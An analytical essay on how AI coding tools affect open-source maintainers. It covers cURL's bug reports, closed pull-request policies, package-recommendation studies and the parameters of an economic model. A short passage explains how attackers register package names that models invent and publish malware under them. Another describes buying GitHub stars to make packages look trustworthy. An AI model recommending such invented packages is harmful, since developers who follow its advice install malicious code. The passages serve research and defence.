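In January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of the bounty, blaming an "explosion of AI slop reports", as Learner recounts. The payments stopped on 1 February, and cURL began taking reports through GitHub instead of HackerOne, a platform for security reports. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026), and cURL returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

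Then the reports improved. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 percent, slightly above its 2024 level, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In late May, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate at more than one a day, four to five times that of 2024. In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg wrote that cURL had received 18 reports within 24 hours one Thursday that month, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier.

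These figures allow a rough estimate of what the team received in a typical ten weeks. The table takes one report a day as the rate for May 2026, works backwards from Stenberg's ratios, and applies the 5 percent from mid-2025 to the whole of that year:

| In ten weeks | 2024 | 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability reports | 16 | 35 | 70 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Other reports | 14 | 33 | 59 |

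In 2025 the team read twice as many reports and found about the same number of real vulnerabilities. In 2026 it found several times as many, but the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities also kept growing. Some of those were still useful because they described ordinary bugs. Stenberg later put these at about 43 percent of 2026 reports, or 30 of the 70. About 29 others identified neither a vulnerability nor a bug, which is more than all the reports the project received over ten weeks in 2024.

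#### Why the reports improved

When a reader asked Stenberg on social media what cURL had done differently, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). cURL had in fact stopped paying for reports a month earlier, which probably put off some people who wanted quick money. But ending the payments cannot explain why the number of reports doubled.

Better AI tools are more likely to be the main cause, since other projects saw the same trend. Stenberg asked about it on Mastodon, a social network, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed it. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who hadn't received a flood of reports had less reason to answer.

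Stenberg wrote in later posts, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*, that by the autumn slop had been practically gone since spring, and that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months. The preprint's figure describes cURL fairly in 2025, but it is now out of date because AI's share of the reports has risen and most of the junk has disappeared.

### Good reports can crowd out people too

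Someone still has to check accurate reports, write fixes and explain the problems to users. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his time on this work, and his wife said for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. He wrote on his blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), that the June release had fewer new features than the team had wanted because security had taken up so much of their time.

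The maintainers then refused vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg wrote that within days they felt relieved and could again review other people's pull requests and fill gaps in the documentation. He said the month reminded them how much fun open source could be. There was no comparison group, and almost anyone would feel better during a month with less work. But how they used the time suggests that the reports had been displacing contact they valued more.

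Since 26 October, cURL has asked people to file all but the most serious vulnerability reports as public GitHub issues, so that outsiders can help assess them. This will raise cURL's issue count for a reason unrelated to its users. In November, Stenberg added 45 of these issues himself after receiving the first batch of findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which uses AI to search open-source code for security flaws.

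The team confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the fix suggested in the last one would have created the weakness it was meant to remove. Stenberg observed that AI tends to find problems "that no user ever ran into", whereas people usually report problems they had while using cURL.

That difference matters for Koren's argument because a bug report from the restaurant developer would have told the calendar's maintainer what she was building and where the package fell short. A scan that finds 45 theoretical faults does not provide that information. Scans can still be very valuable in other ways. An Anthropic employee used the same scanner to find a flaw that, under rare conditions, could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, and cURL moved a release forward by two weeks to fix it.

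#### Do the reporters stay?

In 2025 cURL received more reports, a smaller share of them were useful, and the people who sent them seldom went on to work on the project. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (Geerling, 2026) quotes Stenberg's complaint that reporters argued at length for their findings but would not write a fix or help improve cURL over time. The complaint is one maintainer's impression from a bad year rather than a count.

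The reports became more useful again in 2026, but there is less sign that relationships with reporters recovered. Most reports still come from people who have never submitted anything to cURL, and many of them use pseudonyms. Stenberg finds it annoying when reporters leave even the explanation to the AI. He now asks them to write the first paragraph themselves, since someone who can't describe the flaw in a few sentences probably doesn't understand it.

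cURL is still gaining new contributors. The number of people who have written code for it reached 1,500 in the summer of 2026, four and a half years after it passed 1,000. That is an average of about 111 new authors a year. The June and September releases together added 55 in 126 days, a rate of about 160 a year.

New authors were therefore arriving more than 40 percent faster than the average for the period, the opposite of what a loss of contact would produce. Two releases are a small sample, though, and someone who submits one small fix written by an agent counts as a new author. cURL is also famous and has full-time staff, so it may attract contributors that an obscure package would not.

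Smaller projects have less capacity to handle a surge of reports. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some were now getting hundreds at a time, he said. If each report takes two to eight hours, as he suggested, 100 of them would occupy one person full time for five to 20 weeks. He did not say how many projects were receiving hundreds of reports at a time.

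### Pull requests that maintainers turn away

In January 2026 Steve Ruiz, the creator of the digital whiteboard tldraw, announced that the project would begin closing pull requests from outsiders automatically. He had decided that pull requests no longer saved the project's maintainers work, even though the contributors had already written the code.

In *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026), Ruiz explained that the new pull requests troubled him because they looked good and passed the automated tests but came from people who did not know the project. Many of these people ignored the project's template or disappeared before signing the required legal agreement. Some had opened dozens of pull requests across dozens of other projects. Ruiz had no objection to code written with AI, which he and his team also produce.

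In one case, AI wrote both the issues and the fixes. Ruiz had made a tool that used Claude to turn his hurried notes into detailed issues, and when a note was too vague, Claude sometimes described a bug that did not exist. Strangers then used their own AI agents to write fixes for these issues and submitted them. Someone counting activity on GitHub would have seen each issue and its fix as a user reporting a problem and a volunteer solving it.

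Ruiz compared this with one of his own first contributions to open source. He wanted new arrowheads in Excalidraw, another drawing tool, and sent in the code without asking. The maintainers closed his pull request and told him to open an issue first. They accepted a new version after several rounds of design discussion. Ruiz valued the relationship more than the code. He thinks AI would make the prototypes easier to make today but would not replace the discussion, so tldraw still welcomes bug reports and conversation.

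He gives no count of pull requests for tldraw, but says that Excalidraw received more than twice as many in the last quarter of 2025 as in the quarter before. Other projects have also restricted who can contribute:

- Ladybird, an independent browser engine, stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June 2026, according to *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026).
- The note-taking app Joplin now closes newcomers' pull requests without review, citing limited capacity. Under its announcement, *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, someone who had contributed for a year asked whether they could continue.
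- Frank Wiles, a member of Django's Steering Council, advises maintainers to limit who can open issues and to consider closing the issue tracker at weekends. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (Wiles, 2026), he even suggests leaving GitHub so that contributing takes a little more effort.

In Koren's model, contact falls because users no longer approach the project, but in these cases maintainers are turning people away. Both would reduce the number of outside pull requests that a project accepts, so anyone studying the figures for 2026 will need to know when each project changed its rules. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of those rules for a lack of interest.

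Pointless contributions are also older than AI. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, told Learner that people used to run a spellchecker over the documentation and submit the result, often so they could put "Python contributor" on their CVs. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* notes that creating a contribution has become much easier, while reviewing one has not.

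#### How common the problem is

The broadest figures come from a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, published in October 2026. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, paid for the survey, according to *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026). *L'IA générative réduit de moitié le temps de codage open source*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, says that 59 percent of the maintainers reported more contributions.

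*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents estimated, on average, that about 25 percent of incoming pull requests were slop. Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors put the share at close to a third and named burnout as their main worry.

These figures do not show that useful contributions have fallen. Suppose a project used to receive 100 pull requests a month, none of them slop, and a quarter are slop now. It would need about 133 a month to get the same 100 good ones. If it now receives 150, about 112 are good, so its maintainers get more useful contributions as well as more slop. To know which projects get more useful contributions than before, we would need to know how much their totals grew, but the published figures give only the share of maintainers who saw an increase.

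The 25 percent is also an average of people's estimates rather than a count. Zorz describes the category as "low quality or AI-generated", which could include good code written with AI and bad code written without it.

Most of the maintainers surveyed agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved, but more than half said it had not improved trust within their community. More said that new contributors now need extra mentoring than said they need less. Projects used to gain their next maintainers through mentoring. Ruiz doubts that this still works when a newcomer just has an AI tool write the code, because the newcomer may not learn anything from having it accepted.

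A second study, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026), examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. Most added new code rather than changing existing code.

The peak is hard to interpret. Slop may have become rarer after May, as it did in cURL's security reports, but some projects had stopped taking outside pull requests by then, and tired maintainers may have stopped adding the labels. The labels also depend on maintainers' judgement. Most maintainers gave no reason, and one reason that Vanderose recorded was "looks AI to me".

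Only 14 percent of the flagged pull requests disclosed the use of AI. In the Linux Foundation survey, by contrast, about one in five contributors said they never mention it, and six in ten said they check AI-generated code line by line. People who answer a survey about open source are probably more careful than those whose pull requests get flagged, which would explain how most contributors can behave well while maintainers still spend time dealing with the rest.

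### Newcomers who no longer ask

Missing contact is harder to document than unwanted contact because questions that people never ask leave no record. The most detailed account comes from the team behind stdlib, a JavaScript library for numerical and scientific computing. Last winter they interviewed more than 100 people in and around their community over seven weeks, as part of a US National Science Foundation training programme. The rules forbade them to promote or defend their project, so they mostly listened.

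The training was not about AI, but Averick writes that maintainers, contributors and users kept describing how AI had changed the way people find projects, get help and contribute. The interviewers had not set out to study this, so they had less reason to steer people towards it. But Averick does not report how many interviewees raised the subject, and people connected to one library may not represent open source in general.

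Averick's explanation is that people used to join a community by getting stuck and asking for help in public. The community noticed the newcomer, and the newcomer found out that there was a community. If an AI answers instead, the newcomer solves the problem and neither side learns that the other exists.

A beginner's question about installation reveals no bug and takes time to answer, so a maintainer who counted only useful contacts might be glad to lose it. Its value is that the person asking might later become a contributor, though most never do. A project that lost a hundred such questions might therefore lose one future contributor, or none, and the loss would take years to appear.

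#### The missing counts

No published study appears to have counted issues, discussions and first-time contributors across many projects before and after coding agents came into wide use. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, who say that figures on AI's effects across all of open source are hard to collect because each project runs itself.

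The closest evidence is a study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, based on GitHub's internal data. Reskilll's *How AI Is Changing Open Source* reports that when developers used Copilot, projects received 5.9 percent more code contributions and 3.4 percent more people took part. These gains are small, but they go against the idea that AI reduces participation. However, the study measured people who write code for a project, while Koren's claim is mainly about the much larger number who only install it. A package could gain a few contributors while thousands of users stop filing bug reports.

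Most issues on GitHub are public, so researchers could do much of the missing work. They would need a fixed set of packages and a record of when each changed its contribution rules. They would also have to separate reports by people who hit a problem from reports by people scanning the code, which is difficult now that AI often writes both. Following first-time reporters for a year or two would show whether fewer of them return.

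### A neglected project that agents revived

Agents can also increase a project's activity by doing work that its maintainer has put off. Ben Balter wrote a document-management plugin for the website software WordPress in 2011, and by 2024 he was making only four commits (recorded changes to the code) a year. In 2026, according to *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026), the plugin had its busiest year, with 756 commits by early November, compared with the previous record of 467 in 2021.

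Agents working for Balter made 478 of the 756 commits, and he says he read every change carefully. His long-time co-maintainer, Neil James, made 138, and everyone else, including bots that update the plugin's dependencies, made the other 140. The revival was therefore mostly one maintainer getting more done, a productivity gain that Koren's model already includes. The commit counts are not evidence that more users contacted the maintainers.

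Balter's history with the plugin also shows how much a single contact can matter. James was a stranger when he reported a bug in a sidebar widget in 2017. He went on to make more than a thousand contributions and kept the plugin going while Balter was busy elsewhere. In 2024, a developer at the UK Ministry of Justice twice opened an issue asking for a new release, which is how Balter learned that a government department relied on his work. With a coding agent, either of them might have fixed the problem in their own copy and never written to Balter.

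## Packages that AI models recommend: downloads against engagement

The histories of Balter's plugin and Tailwind show what happened to those projects, but not what would have happened without AI. Comparing many packages can help answer that question, because AI models recommend some packages far more often than others. If AI brings a package users who never contact its maintainer, the recommended packages should gain downloads but little engagement.

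Learner reported in July 2026 that Koren's group had found, in experiments with six coding models, that packages the models often recommended "saw large increases in download numbers", but without the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. Learner gives the result in one sentence and does not name the models, describe how the researchers chose the packages, or say how large the increases were.

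The January preprint contains no such experiment. The CEPR discussion paper has the same abstract as the preprint, which doesn't mention one either. In mid-July, the economics index EconPapers listed only one other 2026 paper by Koren, *The Directions of Technical Change*. The experiment may come from a later revision or from unpublished work. It is probably the project Koren described to Practical AI in April, which compared downloads with GitHub stars. If so, "engagement" may mean mainly stars rather than bug reports or documentation visits. Without the design or the estimates, the result is weak evidence.

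After the experiment, Learner gives the paper's conclusion that, under the traditional business model, open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption". Koren and colleagues derive that conclusion from their model, in the policy section of the January preprint, but a reader could easily take it as the conclusion of the experiment.

### What a comparison of packages can and cannot show

Like the comparison of Stack Overflow with other question sites, a comparison between packages removes changes that affect all of them equally, such as the general fall in public questions. Here are invented monthly figures for an average package in each group:

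| | Downloads before | Downloads after | New stars before | New stars after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often recommended | 1,000 | 3,000 | 20 | 18 |
| Rarely recommended | 1,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 18 |

The recommended packages end up with twice as many downloads as the others and no more stars.

But new stars also fell by 10 percent in both groups. If AI caused that fall, because developers everywhere had stopped browsing GitHub, comparing the two groups would not reveal it. The method can test whether a model's recommendation increases contact as well as downloads, but it can't measure how much contact open source as a whole has lost to AI.

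A package's downloads can also outgrow its engagement without engagement falling. A calendar package might have 100 users, ten of whom contact the maintainer in a year. If agents then install it for 200 people who would never have built a website themselves, downloads triple and the maintainer still hears from ten people. If 70 of the original 100 users also switch to agents and stop making contact, the maintainer hears from only three. Learner's sentence fits both cases, but the preprint predicts something like the second, in which a library "may see rising downloads but falling engagement".

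Another difficulty is that models learn from existing code, so they tend to recommend packages that were already doing well. A package whose downloads had doubled every year might double them again after a model started recommending it, even if the recommendation contributed nothing. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing recommended packages with others that had grown at the same rate beforehand. They could also look for packages that one model did not recommend but its successor did. It would be hard to attribute a jump in downloads just after the successor's release to an older trend.

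Repeat installs by agents, which probably inflated Tailwind's downloads, are harder to correct for. The comparison does not remove them because they add most to the counts of the packages that agents recommend. Counting the projects that list a package as a dependency would help, since each project counts once however often a machine rebuilds it. But agents can still inflate that count by creating many small projects that nobody uses.

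### Which packages models prefer

*Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) provides estimates for comparison from the arrival of an earlier AI tool, GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed lines of code as a programmer typed. Copilot fully supported Python but not R, a language for statistics. In October 2021 GitHub opened it to users of more code editors, and the number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 within a month.

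Over 36 months, Batikas tracked 1,351 packages available in both Python and R. A fork is a developer's own copy of a project on GitHub, often made to change it. Relative to R, Python downloads rose by 10.3 percent and forks by 2.6 percent, so engagement measured by forks grew only about a quarter as much as downloads.

He also sorted the packages by how many others had depended on them before Copilot:

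| Packages by earlier number of dependents | Change in forks | Change in downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | Not significant | Not significant |
| Second quarter | Not significant | +8.7% |
| Third quarter | +2.8% | +29.0% |
| Highest quarter | +5.4% | +8.8% |

Batikas tested which packages the models tended to suggest by having models similar to those in Copilot complete real import statements, the lines where a program names the packages it uses. The models suggested packages from the highest quarter 2.33 times as often. Only those packages gained significantly more new dependents, about one extra every four or five months.

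If recommendations bring downloads without engagement, the gap between the two should be widest for the packages that models recommend most. In these figures, the most recommended packages had the largest rise in forks, and their downloads rose less than twice as much as their forks. The gap was widest in the third quarter, where downloads rose about ten times as much as forks. This doesn't fit very well with the pattern Learner reported, though small differences between the quarters could be due to chance. Forks are also only one kind of contact, and people who fork a package are more involved than most users.

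The study deals fairly well with the possibility that the recommended packages were already gaining downloads. The models also preferred the most established R packages, but those packages did not gain, presumably because few R programmers could get Copilot's suggestions. The models' actual suggestions predicted the gains, while how often a package appeared in training data did not. However, Python is the main language of AI research, so its packages may have gained downloads from the AI boom as well as from Copilot. Batikas found no effect when he repeated the analysis as if Copilot had arrived a year earlier, but that test would not detect a boom that started later.

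His main result concerns variety. He measured it with entropy, which is high when projects spread their dependencies over many packages and low when they concentrate on a few:

$$H = -\sum_i s_i \ln s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is package $i$'s share of all dependencies. The "effective" number of packages, $e^H$, is how many equally popular packages would produce the same entropy. After Copilot, $H$ fell by 0.030 relative to R, which multiplies the effective number by $e^{-0.030}$, or about 0.97, a loss of roughly 28 packages out of 961. Batikas found the same tendency when comparing Rust, which Copilot supported, with Haskell, which it did not.

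A 3 percent loss is small, but Batikas expects agents to cause at least that much. With Copilot, a person still decided which packages to add to a project, while an agent can write the list of dependencies itself. For the maintainer of a less popular package, this may be a bigger threat than users who download the package but never get in touch, because a package that agents never choose loses the downloads as well as the contact.

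In GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development*, Idan Gazit, who leads the company's long-range research team, said that AI was starting to change "what we choose to build with in the first place". The article's example is TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with extra error checking, which grew 66 percent in 2025 and became the most-used language on GitHub. This is weak evidence about packages, because GitHub sells an AI coding tool and TypeScript was already growing before agents came into wide use.

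#### Packages that models made up

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An article from USENIX, an association for computing researchers, explains how attackers exploit this. They notice a name that models keep inventing, publish malicious software under it, and wait for developers to install it on a model's advice. Newer systems still make this mistake, but less often.

These packages are useful for studying recommendations because they had no earlier popularity that could explain their downloads. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, an online timeline of events in open source, records 121,539 downloads of 128 such packages on npm between July 2025 and January 2026, or about 950 per package (135 a month). Some of those installs probably came from people or agents following a model's advice, but others may have come from mirrors or security researchers. These sources can't be separated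 using the totals alone.

### Bought stars and artificial downloads

Downloads by agents might still bring maintainers human attention. A high download count makes a package look popular, so developers may try it, star it and eventually report bugs. If that happened often, the lack of engagement around recommended packages could be temporary.

Two field experiments give some reason to doubt this. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether inflated popularity figures lead developers to adopt a package. They were concerned that an attacker could buy stars to make malicious software look trustworthy.

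For the first experiment, researchers identified 622 Python packages that had appeared in the last week of April 2023 and had public GitHub pages. They picked 100 at random and asked people they knew to star them. For 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each from an online shop. By late May, the median was 19 stars higher for the 75 packages without bought stars than for the untouched packages, and 69 higher for the 25 with bought stars. These increases were visible because the typical new package had no stars.

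Three months after the intervention, Shen and Sood found no effect on downloads, forks, pull requests or issues. Shen, Sood and Weitzel report the same result for bought stars in a journal version of the study.

In the second experiment, a script repeatedly downloaded a random set of Python packages, raising their median download count from about 20 to 100. Three months later, there was again no detectable effect on further downloads or on activity in the projects.

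Shen and Sood acknowledge that their experiments could have missed small effects and that a stronger dose might have persuaded people. Only 25 packages received the larger dose of stars, and the bought stars came from accounts a few weeks old, which a careful developer might have noticed. A hundred downloads is also far fewer than agents can add to a popular package. The star experiment took place in 2023, so it does not show whether today's agents consider star counts when they choose a package.

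Still, the second experiment is a useful check on the result attributed to Koren's group. The script raised downloads without changing engagement because the extra downloads involved no people, and no developer had stopped reading documentation or reporting bugs. A recommended package's downloads could also rise while its engagement stays flat if agents are reinstalling it for the same few users. To show that AI has replaced human contact, researchers would need to know how many people the downloads represent.

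Shen and Sood counted only what they call human downloads, which exclude downloads by automated programs such as known mirrors. They told the two apart by the installation software recorded in the download logs, so downloads by an AI agent that uses the same installer as a person would be counted as human.

Their study also found that, in past data, packages with more human downloads went on to get more of them, but artificially adding downloads did not have this effect. People probably kept installing the successful packages because they were useful. A package's quality could similarly explain a link between models' recommendations and later downloads, by leading models to recommend it and people to install it.

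#### Why stars and downloads differ anyway

Stars and downloads can be far apart for reasons unrelated to AI recommendations. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of toolkits for building AI agents, gives both figures for several Python packages:

| Package | GitHub stars | Downloads per month | Monthly downloads per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic SDK | 3,300 | 103.8 million | About 31,000 |
| AutoGen | 57,500 | 1.4 million | About 24 |
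| MetaGPT | 67,500 | 42,000 | About 0.6 |

Anthropic's package connects programs to its models. Many other packages depend on it, so installing them also installs it, and few people have a reason to star it. MetaGPT seems to attract researchers who copy it for experiments but seldom install it in their own software. Many of AutoGen's stars probably predate a split in the project that divided its users.

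If models tend to recommend packages like Anthropic's, the recommended group will have few stars relative to its downloads, regardless of how AI affects developers' contact with projects. A fair test would therefore follow changes in each package over time instead of comparing ratios between packages. Stars also provide no information about most projects, since the preprint reports that only about 10 million of some 125 million GitHub repositories have ever received one.

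Downloads may be part of a maintainer's reward. Koren and colleagues list them with stars and citations as things that build a reputation and help a career, and a maintainer can put a million monthly downloads on a CV even if no users get in touch. But Shen and Sood point out that a signal loses its value once it becomes easy to produce regardless of quality. If employers learn that agents can multiply a package's downloads without adding users, they will be less impressed by high download counts, even when the users are real.

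## Whether coding agents caused the declines, and how the paper's model uses them

No published experiment isolates the effect of coding agents on developers' contact with open-source projects, so the timing of the declines is important evidence. The two declines the preprint relies on most, at Stack Overflow and Tailwind, both began when coding agents were almost unknown, so agents are unlikely to have started them.

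### The declines and the tools, by date

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of coding agents. They dropped 2024 from the analysis because they found so few signs from that year in an early run. Adoption began to climb at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and climbed faster from mid-May, when several competitors appeared. It slowed that autumn and picked up again at the start of 2026.

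| Date | Contact with projects | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Stack Overflow gets about 109,000 questions in the month | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Early 2023 | Starting point for Tailwind's 40 percent fall in documentation traffic | Chatbots and code completion |
| May 2023 | End of the data behind the 25 percent estimate for Stack Overflow | Chatbots and code completion |
| December 2024 | Stack Overflow gets about 18,000 questions | Agents still rare |
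| February 2025 | | Anthropic releases Claude Code |
| September 2026 | Stack Overflow gets 969 questions | Agents in wide use |

The preprint's only causal estimate therefore includes almost no effect of coding agents. The number of monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell between November 2022 and September 2026, but 84 percent of that drop had occurred by December 2024, so agents can hardly account for more than the remaining 16 percent.

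Agents may have contributed to the steeper percentage falls since then. But chatbots also improved over those months, and people have little reason to stay and answer questions on a site that gets few of them.

Wathan published no figure for traffic to Tailwind's documentation at the start of 2025, so his data don't show how much it had already fallen before agents spread.

When Slashdot covered the preprint, one reader objected that the fall in Stack Overflow activity after ChatGPT's release "has nothing to do with 'vibe coding'". The reader is right in the usual sense of the term. But the preprint defines it broadly enough to include someone who asked ChatGPT about Tailwind in 2023, so the early data are relevant to its argument. Those data provide very little evidence about agents that select the packages themselves.

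Researchers could use the adoption dates for a better test. Robbes and colleagues recorded when each of 26,883 projects first showed signs of an agent, and most of those projects presumably depend on other people's packages. If agents reduce contact, bug reports should have started falling earlier for packages whose users adopted agents earlier. Chatbots would confound this comparison less, since they reached everyone at about the same time.

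### Measuring how much code AI writes

The preprint's main measure of adoption comes from Daniotti et al. (2026), who trained a classifier to recognise functions (self-contained blocks of code) written by AI. For human examples, they mainly used Python functions from 2018, before capable coding models existed. For matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written 96 percent of the time. It is somewhat less accurate on code from people's real exchanges with language models.

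They applied it to functions that 160,097 developers contributed to open-source Python projects on GitHub between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of US contributors' new functions. The share was 23 or 24 percent in Germany and France, 20 percent in India, and lower in Russia and China. ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* gives the US share in 2022 as 5 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), put the US figure at 30.1 percent, which may be why Koren and colleagues write "29–30%".

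All of this code predates Claude Code, so the 29 percent reflects chatbots and code completion. A developer could use both and still choose her own packages and read about them.

Robbes and colleagues measured the use of coding agents specifically. They limited their sample to active projects with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and looked for traces such as instruction files named CLAUDE.md or commits that list an agent as co-author. By 21 February 2026, 12.08 percent of the projects had such files or had told their version-control software to ignore them. Of the remaining projects, 11.51 percent had agent-assisted commits, which brings the total to 22.20 percent of the sample.

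Their higher estimate, 28.66 percent, allows for agent use that leaves no trace. Among projects with agent files, 61 percent also had visible agent commits. If commits reveal the same share of the projects that use agents but have no agent files, the 12,951 found through commits imply a total of about 21,220. The researchers call this a very rough approximation.

The two studies' 29 percent figures match by coincidence, since one is a share of functions and the other a share of projects. A project counts as an adopter after a single agent-assisted commit. Among adopters, the median share of commits made with an agent since adoption was 6.7 percent.

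Counts of declared AI use are lower still. RedMonk, an analyst firm, found a declared AI author or co-author on under 1 percent of commits to fifteen large projects in the first half of 2026. Among 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most, the share with any explicit marker of AI use was 4.13 percent over the same six months. That share rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026.

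Most of that gap comes from the choice of projects. The markers RedMonk looked for appear on 3.57 percent of commits in the larger group. RedMonk picked projects with many contributors and deliberately favoured software written in C, while the larger group includes many smaller and newer repositories run by companies.

Declared use is a minimum estimate of actual use. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, explain that code completion happens inside the editor, so a finished repository doesn't reveal whether anyone used it. Agents leave more evidence, but users can turn off the co-author line or commit the code themselves. A classifier can detect some of this undeclared use because it examines the code itself, which is a large part of why its figure is so much higher.

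| What was counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US contributors' new Python functions, judged by a classifier | End of 2024 | 29% |
| GitHub projects with any trace of an agent | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| Commits with a declared AI marker, most depended-on packages | July 2026 | 5% |
| Commits with a declared AI author or co-author, fifteen large projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |

Koren and colleagues twice say adoption went "from near-zero to majority usage within two years", but the 29 percent they cite is well short of a majority. The preprint's only figure above half comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that Claude writes 70 to 90 percent of the code there. Anthropic makes Claude, so its programmers are hardly typical. Agents have spread fast enough that the description may have become accurate since January, but the preprint's data did not support it.

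A bigger difficulty is that none of these figures measures the quantity the model uses, the share of a package's users who reach it only through an AI. Daniotti and Robbes studied people who write code for open-source projects. Someone who builds a restaurant website with an agent and never publishes the code is the kind of user the theory is about, but she appears in neither dataset. The true share could be well above or well below 29 percent.

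### From adoption to lost reward

In the model, each user picks a package and then decides whether to use it directly or through an AI. The symbol $\zeta$ (zeta) is the productivity of the AI route relative to the direct one, so the two are equally productive at $\zeta = 1$. People differ in which route suits them, and $\theta$ (theta) measures how readily they switch when one route improves. The vibe-coding share $v$, the fraction who choose the AI, is

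$$v = \frac{\zeta^{\theta}}{1+\zeta^{\theta}}$$

With $\theta = 3$, about 30 percent of users choose an AI that is a quarter less productive than direct use. Half choose it when the two are equally productive, and 70 percent do when the AI is a third more productive. A fairly small improvement in the tools can therefore raise adoption quickly.

A second equation turns adoption into lost reward:

$$\pi = \bar{\pi}(1-v)$$

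Here $\pi$ is the maintainer's average reward per user, and $\bar{\pi}$ is what that reward would be if everyone used the package directly. If 70 percent of users switch to AI, the reward falls by 70 percent.

Koren and colleagues assume the second equation and do not estimate it from data. It implies that a user who comes through an AI is worth nothing to the maintainer, while a direct user is worth as much as before. Tailwind does not fit the claim about direct users well, because the remaining visits to its documentation also became less valuable.

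#### The 70 percent case

The preprint works through an example with $v = 0.7$ and $\theta = 3$. It gives no source for the 0.7, so that value is best read as an illustration of high adoption.

In the model, the AI option makes packages more useful by a factor of $(1-v)^{-1/\theta}$, or about 1.49. Developers build new packages partly from existing ones, so this also lowers their costs. The saving is only about 12 percent, because existing software makes up a third of the inputs to a new package and labour makes up the rest.

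The next step is to ask how much reward maintainers could lose before fewer people start new projects. The paper shows that the number of new projects holds up only if

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} \geq (1-v)^{\omega}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reward per user before vibe coding. The exponent $\omega$ (omega) combines the model's other parameters and comes to 0.1 here. Since $0.3^{0.1}$ is about 0.89, reward can fall by about 11 percent at most. The assumed equation makes it fall by 70 percent.

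With the paper's preferred parameter values and $v = 0.7$, its model also predicts that, in the long run, about 74 percent fewer projects get started and 70 percent fewer packages are available. The average quality of the remaining packages falls by only 5 percent, but users get about 36 percent less value from open source, mainly because they have fewer packages to choose from.

The model also has a short run, in which developers build with AI while users still deal with projects directly. The same values then give about 16 percent more new projects and no change in the number shared. A rise in new projects today would therefore not contradict the theory, and the preprint does not give the length of the short run, so the long-run prediction is hard to test for now.

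#### What the observed declines contribute

The preprint presents the falls in Stack Overflow questions and Tailwind traffic as reasons to believe that AI use replaces direct contact, but doesn't use them in any of these calculations. Its parameter values come from other data. For example, it uses the spread of GitHub stars to determine how unequal packages are. For how easily users substitute one package for another, it uses an estimate from a study of video game and console sales in the United States between 1994 and 2002.

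The model's results would therefore be the same whether Tailwind's traffic had fallen by 10 percent or 90 percent. Better data on developers' contact with projects would make the assumption more or less believable, but would change the results only if someone used the data to estimate the second equation.

Whether users end up worse off depends most on $\theta$. Koren and his co-authors obtain a value of about 2.8 by combining "observed adoption shares" with field experiments in which AI raised productivity by 26 to 56 percent. They don't say which adoption share they used, but to get 2.8 from their formula it must have been between about 48 and 71 percent, again far above 29 percent.

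Using 29 percent instead gives very different values. Combined with the lowest productivity gain from the experiments, 26 percent, it implies a $\theta$ of about 1.5. Daniotti et al. have their own estimate of the gain, 3.6 percent more commits at 29 percent AI use, and that implies a $\theta$ of nearly 10. (They think 3.6 percent is probably too low because of errors in detecting AI code.) The table shows what each value would mean when 70 percent of users come through an AI:

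| Value of $\theta$ | Based on | Fall in reward that new projects can survive | Long-run change in value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29% adoption, 26% gain | 22% | About zero |
| 3 | The preprint's choice | 11% | −36% |
| 9.7 | 29% adoption, 3.6% gain | 4% | −53% |

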